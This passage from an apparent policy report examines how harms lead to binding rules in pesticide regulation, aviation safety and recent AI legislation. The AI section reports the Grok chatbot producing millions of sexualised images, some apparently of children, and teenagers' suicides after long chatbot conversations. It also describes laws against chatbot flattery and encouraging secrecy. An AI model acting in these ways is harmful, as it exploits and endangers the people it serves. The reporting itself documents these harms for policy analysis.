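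Restrictions on DDT and disapproval of its use probably led to deaths in some places, but nobody knows how many. An estimate would have to assume how well DDT would have kept working as resistance spread, and who would have paid for it. The figure of millions depends on the most favorable assumption about both. The claim that millions died also spread for political reasons. Families who lost children to malaria had no voice in American politics, and the children's deaths became an argument there when opponents of regulation found them useful.

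### Chlorpyrifos

The clearest example of who gets protected first is chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that attacks the nervous system. Under the children's standard, the EPA agreed with manufacturers in June 2000 to end nearly all use in homes, where parents had sprayed it against cockroaches and termites. Farmers kept most of their uses. Researchers who followed children in New York then linked exposure before birth to lower IQ scores, and in 2007 campaigners petitioned the EPA to ban the chemical on food.

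The EPA proposed a ban in 2015 and abandoned it in 2017 under a new administration. A court forced the agency to act in 2021, another court overturned the resulting rule in 2023, and in late 2024 the EPA proposed to let farmers keep using the chemical on 11 crops. Families living beside the fields could still be exposed to it for a generation after officials judged it too risky to use in homes.

### Glyphosate in court and in Congress

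Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer at the doses people are exposed to. Tens of thousands of people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, sued its maker, Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. Their lawsuits linked a scattered and disputed harm to named people and a company they could blame.

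In 2025 Bayer and its allies asked legislatures for protection from such suits, and North Dakota and Georgia passed laws limiting them. Supporters then put similar language into the federal farm bill, in the part on fruit, vegetable and other specialty crops (farmdoc daily, 2026). This was quiet politics, and it failed once it drew public attention. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican allied with the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, led the effort to remove the language, and in April 2026 the House voted 280 to 142 to do so. A group that Bayer founded warned that the vote would raise grocery prices, according to Agri-Pulse's *House votes to remove pesticide shield language from farm bill*. *Political Language, Causal Stories, and Pesticide Regulation* had described this tactic years earlier, explaining that manufacturers began to compete for public support with their own causal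 stories after they lost their closed circle in Washington.

Eight weeks later the Supreme Court gave Bayer most of what the House had refused. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million after finding that Monsanto should have warned him about cancer. The justices ruled 7–2 that because the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning, states could not hold the company liable for leaving one out (Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026)). Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that a label can violate the federal law even after the EPA has approved it. Failure-to-warn claims make up the vast majority of the Roundup cases, according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label* (2026).

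In April the industry needed Congress to pass a law to stop the suits, but by July, after the ruling, campaigners needed one to bring them back. Senate Republicans voted down an attempt in August, as SEJ's *Senate Republicans Vote Down Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability* (2026) reported. Glyphosate's defenders also point to an invisible benefit. The Breakthrough Institute's *Supreme Court Ruling Helps Preserve Farmers' Access to Glyphosate* (2026) argues that without the product farmers would turn to costlier and more harmful weed control.

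On 6 December the farm committees of both chambers released a compromise bill. In *Despite Key Victories, Farm Bill Deal Perpetuates a Broken Food System*, a statement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, Fox (2026) objects that the bill would delay the EPA's pesticide safety reviews by five years and give the Agriculture Department more influence over the agency's decisions, much as the 1975 amendments did. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Luna sounds the alarm on farm bill extending pesticide safety reviews* that Luna plans an amendment to remove the delay.

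### How the predictions do

The evidence mostly supports Prediction 2, which we tested by asking whether a producer's main products were still on sale ten years after good evidence of harm. Chlorpyrifos easily meets that test. DDT is the exception, since it was banned just ten years after *Silent Spring*, but most of its market had already gone. The test is cruder than it looked, because a company that sells both an old pesticide and its replacement may lose little when the old one is withdrawn. The 1996 law is a better example than any single product, because the industry preferred its strict standard to the one it replaced. The House vote of 2026 counts against the prediction, though the industry recovered most of its loss within two months without winning over the public.

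Prediction 3 is right more often about the content of rules than about their timing. Rules addressed the most recent alarm, covering DDT after the harm to birds, then residues and children's exposure after Alar. They covered farm workers much later and less fully. The timing fits less well because a book set off the first burst of rulemaking and a court ruling set off the second, and neither was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The 1996 law also came seven years after the Alar broadcast.

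The farm workers show that prediction 1 holds only if the victims, or someone acting for them, can organise. The pesticide disputes test prediction 4 only weakly. The malaria argument damaged Carson's reputation but did not bring DDT back to American farms, perhaps because people who have forgotten the dying robins can still see that eagles have recovered. The disputes don't test prediction 5, since nobody involved was trying to prevent a sudden catastrophe.

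## Aviation: what happens when every failure makes the news?

An airliner crash can kill a hundred people or more in seconds. By evening, reporters have pictures of the wreckage, the airline has the names of those aboard, and investigators are looking for the flight recorders, which usually help them establish the cause within a year or two. Harm from pesticide residues has none of these features, so prediction 1 should hold more easily in aviation than almost anywhere else.

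Airlines also have a reason to want flying to be safe because frightened passengers can drive or stay at home. That incentive is weaker for any one company. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied American crashes between 1960 and 1985 and found that a serious one cost the airline's shareholders only about 1% of their shares' value. A general fear of flying costs far more. In the last three months of 2001, American airlines carried nearly a fifth fewer passengers than a year earlier, and Congress voted $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees to keep them going. A careless airline can therefore hurt careful ones, so they have reason to want rules that bind everybody, as the larger antitoxin makers did in 1902.

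### Rules the industry asked for

President Coolidge signed the first American aviation safety law, the Air Commerce Act, on 20 May 1926. According to a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying today, industry leaders urged him to sign because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* describes skies filling with unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots, which seemed likely to lead to disaster. The new rules required licences for commercial pilots and for aircraft flying between states, with a $500 fine for failing to apply.

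The regulator was also responsible for promoting the industry. The law, reproduced in Eno Center for Transportation's *1926 Air Commerce Act* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce the duty "to foster air commerce". Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry only in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, Wilson's purest case of client politics, was separate from safety regulation. The board had no power over flights within a single state, and passengers flying within California paid roughly half as much as those flying similar distances between states. Most of the big airlines fought to keep the system. Congress ended it in 1978 but left the safety rules in place. Fares fell, and so did the rate of fatal accidents, which suggests that passengers' safety had not depended on protecting airlines from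 competition.

### Three laws that followed crashes

| Crash | Deaths | Law | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, 30 June 1956 | 128 | Federal Aviation Act, 23 August 1958 | 26 months |
| Colgan Air flight 3407 crashes near Buffalo, New York, 12 February 2009 | 50 | Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act, 1 August 2010 | 18 months |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crash, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 346 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 27 December 2020 | 21 months after the second crash |

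In 1956, pilots over much of the American West avoided other aircraft by looking out the window. A controller in Salt Lake City knew that both airliners expected to cross the same line at the same time, at 21,000 feet, but he had no duty to warn them. The Federal Aviation Act created the agency that became the FAA, put civilian and military flights under a single air traffic control system, and moved safety rulemaking out of the Civil Aeronautics Board.

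This reform began before the collision. Months earlier, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan for the country's crowded airspace, and in 1957 Curtis recommended a single independent agency. Then in April and May 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill the day after the May collision. As with the 1938 drug law, reformers had worked out most of the remedy before the disaster drew attention to it.

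The Colgan law is the clearest example of what bereaved families can achieve, and also of what they can get wrong. As the Colgan plane approached Buffalo, it slowed almost to a stall, the point at which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Investigators also criticised the crew for chatting during the approach and found that both pilots were probably tired. The victims' relatives made dozens of trips to Washington, and Congress passed a law on fatigue, stall training and pilots' records. Its best-known provision requires co-pilots to hold the same licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, up from the 250 hours co-pilots needed before.

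Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, the captain about 3,400 and the co-pilot about 2,200. Colgan hired the captain with about 600 hours, so the rule would have delayed his career, but he would have qualified long before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, issued 25 recommendations, and none was for a minimum number of hours. A study of more than 2,000 recruits at regional airlines, published in 2010, found that those who arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours did best in training. The researchers mostly worked at aviation colleges, whose graduates benefit from a lower threshold, so their result should be discounted somewhat. But nobody has produced good evidence that a minimum of 1,500 hours is better than, say, 1,000.

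Defenders of the rule point out that after the Colgan crash, no American airline had another major fatal crash until 2025. But that good record began four years before the rule took effect in 2013, and better-aimed provisions deserve some of the credit. The hours rule survives partly because any legislator can explain it and partly because pilots' unions defend it, since a shortage of qualified pilots raises pay. Regional airlines blame it for flights they have dropped from small towns. The pilots' database addresses a real problem in the Colgan case, where the airline did not know about all the flying tests its captain had failed. It interested almost nobody, and the FAA finished the rule for it in 2021.

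The 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, 189 people died. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the planes fly. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but those victims were still statistical. After 157 people died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, other countries grounded the plane, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019.

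One of the dead was Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American whose great-uncle was Ralph Nader. Her parents became leading campaigners for a new law. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA, airlines and pilots about safety-critical flight-control systems, protects employees who report problems, and gives the FAA more control over the company staff who certify aircraft on its behalf. Three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law, little noticed outside the industry, that made it harder for the FAA to take certification work back from manufacturers.

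The 2020 law also required a modern crew-alerting system on any remaining MAX model that wasn't certified within two years. Boeing missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress waived it in exchange for some smaller improvements, over the objections of victims' families. Public attention had faded by then, as Downs would have expected.

### Reporting a mistake without being punished

Aviation's best-known way of learning about dangers before they kill people began with a near miss. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's account, *ASRS*, traces the idea of a national reporting system to United's failure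 to share its warning.

The FAA tried to run the scheme itself in 1975, but pilots wouldn't use it. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), they did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, and many believed it had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions. So in April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over as an "honest broker". The FAA still pays for the system and acts on its findings.

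A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. Staff check it for crimes and accidents, which they pass on with the names attached. They remove everything that could identify the people in any other report, return the reporter's name on a detachable strip as proof of filing, and put the rest in a database that anyone can search. The FAA promises never to ask who sent a report. If it learns of a violation some other way, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out when a reporter escapes the fine or suspension:

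- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

Until 1979 the protection was much wider, and a single report could shield everybody involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to abolish what he called blanket immunity because it got in the way of enforcement. Pilots' organisations and a congressional subcommittee objected, and he settled for narrowing it.

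By 2001 the system had received half a million reports. Its alerts have led airports to resurface slippery runways and mapmakers to correct charts. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one airport may only mean that its pilots have become more willing to report. The system gets people to report by removing names, but this also loses political attention, because journalists and legislators respond to names. The reports influence engineers and regulators who already want to know about problems.

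### 15,214 close approaches

On the night of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American air accident since November 2001.

The helicopter was following a published route with a 200-foot ceiling along the Potomac River. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane landing on the airport's runway 33, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the NTSB counted 15,214 events in which helicopters and airliners came close to each other near the airport, out of 944,179 commercial flights (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of those events, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

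Controllers had tried to get the helicopter route changed years before the DCA midair collision, as NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They kept asking in the following years, and members recalled that their managers never explained why they did nothing. The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because hotspots were for traffic on the ground.

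There were also many near-miss reports. Controllers filed 520 safety reports about the airport through their own confidential scheme between 2011 and 2023, and airline pilots filed 85 about close calls with helicopters between early 2020 and late 2024. FAA staff reviewed 874 events that an automatic system had flagged around the airport and classed none of them as near collisions. The army took little part in this reporting. Its safety manager had no reports of near collisions, and helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. One operator that did learn of these alarms changed its procedures.

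Homendy told reporters in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the data at any time, and called its failure "stronger than an oversight", according to FlightGlobal. Some of this is hindsight, since busy airports produce many close approaches, most of them harmless, and the NTSB concedes that there is no standard definition of "too close". But controllers had singled out this stretch of river, so hindsight is a weak excuse. The official causes identified by the NTSB include the route's placement, the failure to review it and the failure to act on recommendations.

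The FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the crash. Controllers had been requesting its removal for about a decade.

Some near misses do prompt action. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 16,000 feet. Nobody died, but passengers filmed the hole. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and later limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build. Officials and the public learned of the danger together, as Birkland requires of a potential focusing event. The 15,214 events over the Potomac were recorded in databases, where the public was unlikely to see them.

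### The bill that followed

Since 2020, aircraft near busy airports have had to broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out. They do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had pressed for wider use of ADS-B In after earlier collisions. In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA replied that current requirements "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety". NTSB simulations later showed that a system using ADS-B In could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The actual warning came about 20 seconds before impact and did not tell them where to look.

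The ROTOR Act, which would require the receivers, passed the Senate without opposition in December 2025. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks" that it did not specify (OPB, *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support*, 2026). Relatives had travelled to the Capitol for the House vote, which was 264 to 133, one vote short of the two-thirds the bill needed under fast-track rules (Reuters, *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support*, 2026). The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April, and in July the NTSB was still urging the two chambers to reconcile their bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026).

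Congressional negotiators reached a deal on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. Under the terms set out in Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026), aircraft that must broadcast their position would also have to carry working receivers by the end of 2031. Military flights would lose their exemption from broadcasting on routine and training trips but keep it for special missions. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country. Neither chamber had voted on the compromise when its sponsors announced it, and they expected to attach it to a year-end package, perhaps the bill to fund the government (ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026)).

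After more than 22 months, the families of the 67 people killed still had no law, even though a unanimous Senate and the official investigators were on their side. The main obstacle was the armed forces, an organised interest that Wilson's examples mostly leave out. The FAA, whose failures were listed first among the causes, said it supported the technology and would review the text, according to Little Apple Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026).

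### The infant on a parent's lap

US airlines let a child under two fly free on a parent's lap, but no adult can hold on to a child in a crash. In July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 broke up while landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Jan Brown, the chief flight attendant, had told parents to put their babies on the floor and brace them, as her training required, and 22-month-old Evan Tsao died. She spent decades campaigning for a rule that every infant must have a safety seat. The NTSB and, in 1996, a White House commission also supported such a rule. The FAA still refused to require the seats, even though the death had a named victim and an obvious cause.

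The FAA opposed requiring child safety seats on aircraft because parents who had to buy another ticket might drive instead, and driving is much more dangerous. The agency made this argument to Congress in 1995, and the NTSB rated its response unacceptable (NTSB, *Summary Board Action*). In August 2005 the FAA formally declined to make the rule. Its administrator, Marion Blakey, said that forcing some families to drive meant "inadvertently putting too many families at risk" (quoted in Shackelford, *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft*, 2005).

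A rule requiring safety seats for infants on planes could save few lives. Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005) reported that, by the FAA's count, the seats would have prevented three deaths in 25 years. Another FAA estimate was five in ten years. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel, so a family that drives 1,000 miles instead of flying creates roughly a one in 100,000 chance of a death. Half a million such trips in a decade would cause about five deaths and cancel the benefit of the seats, even on the higher estimate. That is 50,000 trips a year, or perhaps 100,000 if the families keep to motorways, which are safer than the average road.

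University of Washington Magazine's *Airplane seating requirements could mean more infant and toddler deaths* describes research that put the break-even point at 5 to 10% of families switching to cars. This threshold is higher partly because the researchers counted only young children's deaths, not those of parents, siblings, or people in other cars. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) concluded that a rule would cause 72 more deaths than it prevented over ten years. If the seats would save five infants in that time, the estimate implies about 77 extra road deaths, or 15 for each infant saved.

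All of this depends on how many parents would drive instead of flying. Nobody knows that number, and airlines could shrink it by selling cheap infant seats, which many already offered at half price. Still, the FAA has the better case unless the infant fare is close to zero. Its decision is a rare example of an agency protecting statistical victims at the expense of an identified one. Airlines and parents both preferred the cheaper option, which helped.

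The months after September 2001 came closer to a natural experiment. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the following year because people avoided flying, around six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, economists at Cornell, put the total at up to 2,300. Others doubt that switching to cars explains so much of the rise in road deaths. Su and colleagues found the rise concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and linked it to stress and drinking. The Cornell team also estimated that new baggage screening in 2002 led enough passengers to drive instead of fly to cause about 129 road deaths in three months. Almost nobody blames a road death on airport security, so critics of the rule had no identifiable victims to present at a hearing.

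### Predictions 1 and 3, and a failure for 4

The evidence mostly fits Prediction 1. Each of the three laws followed deaths that people could trace to a particular airline, manufacturer or failure of control, and in 2010 and 2020 relatives did much of the lobbying. Where the relatives live also matters. Lion Air's victims were nearly all Indonesian, and their deaths alone changed little in Washington. The prediction clearly fails for infant seats. Private flying also fits poorly, since small planes kill about 350 Americans a year, many times the average airline toll, yet face looser rules. Those crashes are sudden and the victims are identifiable, but each crash kills only a few people, often including the person at fault, and there is seldom a large company to blame.

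Prediction 3 is nearly right about timing, as the table shows, and mostly right about content. Congress dealt with airspace after a collision, pilots after a pilot's error, and flight-control software after a software failure. Boeing's next public failure was a door panel that workers had put back without its bolts, and the next fatal airline disaster was another collision. In each case investigators had established the cause, so the rules usually addressed a real problem. The exception is the 1,500-hour rule, which came from Congress and the families rather than the investigators.

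Prediction 4 fails in its simple form. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from 2009 to 2025, and no movement formed to abolish their safety rules. A crash anywhere in the world reminds passengers what the rules are for, and the cost of the rules is hidden in the ticket price. The rules did weaken, but out of public view, in the 2018 law on certification and in the control tower at Reagan National. Until 2023, a supervisor there had to record the time and reason whenever one controller took over both the helicopters and the airliners. The tower dropped that requirement, and one controller was handling both on the night of the 2025 collision.

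Aviation provides little evidence about prediction 2, because the harm from a crash is sudden and concentrated. It provides none about prediction 5, because plane crashes were already familiar to everyone involved.

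## Which harms from AI have led to binding rules?

Most binding rules on AI date from 2024 or later, and states have written nearly all of those in the United States. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed one major law on a harm from AI, which deals with fake sexual images. State legislatures passed more than a hundred AI laws in 2025 alone. The European Union passed its AI Act, which covers many uses of the technology, in 2024.

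### Bills and laws by subject

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Of the 144 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI has fabricated to seem real. Only 28 placed specific duties on companies that build or use AI.

The table's first three rows come from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), a count made before the year ended. The other rows come from two publications by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

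| Subject | Period | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Most of 2025 | 301 | 68 |
| Government's own use of AI | Most of 2025 | 64 | 13 |
| Health care | Most of 2025 | 83 | 9 |
| Broad rules against biased algorithms | 2025 | Dozens | 0 |
| Safety of frontier models | 2025 | No count | 2 |
| Companion chatbots | January to June 2026 | More than 100 | 14 |

States had passed 109 AI laws of all kinds by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

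The totals depend heavily on what each tracker includes. For the whole of 2025, MultiState found 144 laws and the NYU centre found 159. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 20, because it followed only the 210 bills that might affect private companies. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, put 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes combined. Trackers also count a bill that sets up a study group the same as a ban. Comparisons between subjects are therefore safest within a single tracker. In MultiState's, 23% of deepfake bills became law, compared with 11% of health bills.

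### Fake intimate images

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn her photos into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed online for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Berry campaigned for it. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House then passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

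The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish a real or fabricated intimate image of someone without their consent, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. It also requires websites and apps to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which took effect a year after the law was enacted.

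Large technology companies, including Meta, Google and Snap, supported the bill. Its main critics were digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that people would use the 48-hour deadline to get lawful pictures taken down, because platforms would delete pictures quickly rather than check them carefully. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, welcomed the criminal penalties but shared this worry. The critics may be right, but people whose lawful posts are removed seldom get as much attention as a schoolgirl testifying about a fake nude.

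The bill was also easier to pass than prediction 1 requires, because its heaviest penalties fall on people with no lobby. The same is true of state deepfake laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier count, covers 136 laws. Of these, 110 placed no duties on private companies that build or use AI, and most of the 110 punished particular uses of it. MultiState calls deepfakes an "easy target" for legislators. The deepfake laws are good evidence that harms to identifiable victims lead to rules, but weaker evidence that they lead to rules against firms.

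In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress women and children in photographs and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The federal law was badly suited to this. It covered people who publish images and platforms that host them, and its removal duty would not apply for another four months. It did little to address companies whose own tools make the images, because the earlier cases had involved classmates and obscure apps. Officials reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Britain brought into force a law against creating such images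 and promised to ban tools designed for it. The US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. X restricted the feature. This sequence closely fits prediction 3, because the first law covered the first kind of case and the Grok scandal then moved attention to the companies that supply the tools.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents found that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, and in August they sued its maker, OpenAI. Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September.

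Chat logs gave these families a kind of evidence rarely available to relatives of people who die by suicide, but the logs do not establish what caused the deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Institute for Law & AI notes that many things affect a person's mental health, and that companies often control the data that could show how much a product contributed.

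California's first chatbot law, SB 243, passed the Assembly by 59 to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, four weeks after the hearing. Like the 1938 drug law, it was already in progress before the event people connect with it. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January, after Garcia's lawsuit but before Adam's death. The law requires companies to make clear that a companion chatbot is not human when a user might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Companies must also remind children every three hours to take a break, and take measures to keep sexual content from them.

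Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the products could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers. He said the bill might amount to banning children from using the technology. Trade groups had lobbied hard against it, and it failed despite support from grieving parents.

That result lasted less than a year. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents when the software detects a threat of self-harm. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it is the only American law of its kind to require both a risk assessment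 for child users and an independent audit. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that companies must either establish every user's age or treat everyone as a minor.

OpenAI supported the bill. In January it had agreed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to back a joint ballot measure on the subject, so it had reason to expect some rules and to prefer ones it had helped shape.

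New York went further on 28 October with a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a chatbot is talking to a child, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that it is a real person with feelings. The state can seek damages, shut down the chatbot or have its data destroyed, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Earlier that month, eight states had sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

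Both parties passed these laws. Brennen found that eight states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers enacted chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, as did six states where Democrats held all three. Republican bills were more likely to require strict age checks and parental control. The deaths of named victims seem to have led more legislators to introduce bills, but they did not make any particular bill likely to pass. The 14 laws came from more than 100 bills, about the same success rate as AI bills in general.

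Critics think some of the rules will do harm that is hard to see. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against time limits and age checks for all users, both of which are in Adam's Law, although she supports special handling of conversations about suicide. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, receives money from technology companies, but the concern is reasonable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them may have found help that way. Nobody can identify which teenagers are alive because of a chatbot, so a rule that cut such conversations short would look successful even if some people died for lack of them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum raised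 a more practical problem with the New York law. She told Levy that several of its categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary friendly conversation ends.

### Bias in hiring, credit and benefits

Suppose a lending program rejects 30% of applicants from one district and 25% of otherwise similar applicants from another. An auditor would need about 1,250 applications from each district to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small lender might never receive that many applications.

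In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. No scandal prompted it; Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, had worked on the idea with legislators in other states. The law required both developers and business users of AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. The business users also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the effects of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

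Business groups complained about the cost, and legislators could not agree on a compromise. In August 2025 they postponed the law to June 2026, and before that date they replaced it with SB 26-189, so the original law never bound anyone. Brennen says SB 26-189 significantly scaled back the law's scope. Due to take effect in January 2027, it drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mostly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision and to explain unfavourable ones, which looks much like the "notices" in the table of predictions.

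Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Every other broad bill against algorithmic discrimination that year also failed. Brennen and colleagues partly blame the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes, which made discrimination a partisan issue.

The distribution of costs probably mattered too. A law on frontier models binds perhaps ten companies, whereas Colorado's could reach any bank, hospital, landlord or employer that used a covered system. Most such businesses already belong to a trade association with lobbying experience. They faced applicants who did not know that anyone had wronged them, an imbalance that fits Olson's theory well.

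The European Union's history is similar, though its law started out stronger. The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The Act classifies systems that screen job applicants, score credit or decide on benefits as "high-risk". Providers must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Legislators could point to a scandal in the Netherlands, where tax officials, partly guided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

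These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay in November, with good reason, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that negotiators reached a political agreement the following spring to move the start to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay postponed protection against less visible harms, such as being rejected for a job by a hiring program. But the same package added a ban on systems that make intimate images without consent, which the Commission had not proposed and which legislators demanded after the Grok scandal.

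Rules on narrower subjects have fared better. At least six states, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, passed laws in early 2026 restricting how health insurers use AI. Patients know when their insurer refuses to pay for an operation, and their doctors, who belong to professional associations, are usually angry too.

California produced the clearest exception to prediction 2. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must find other support for the decision, and the worker must receive a notice. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) quotes Lorena Gonzalez, head of the state's union federation, celebrating this and three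 related laws, for which unions had campaigned for years. The ban covers dismissed workers, who know what happened to them and have coworkers, but not rejected job applicants, who usually have neither advantage.

Even when a rule about AI in hiring passes, it may bind employers very little. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) describes a new generation of employment rules that require proof of fairness. But the firm sells compliance advice, which gives it a reason to emphasise such duties, and New York's experience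 suggests waiting for evidence before assuming that employers obey them.

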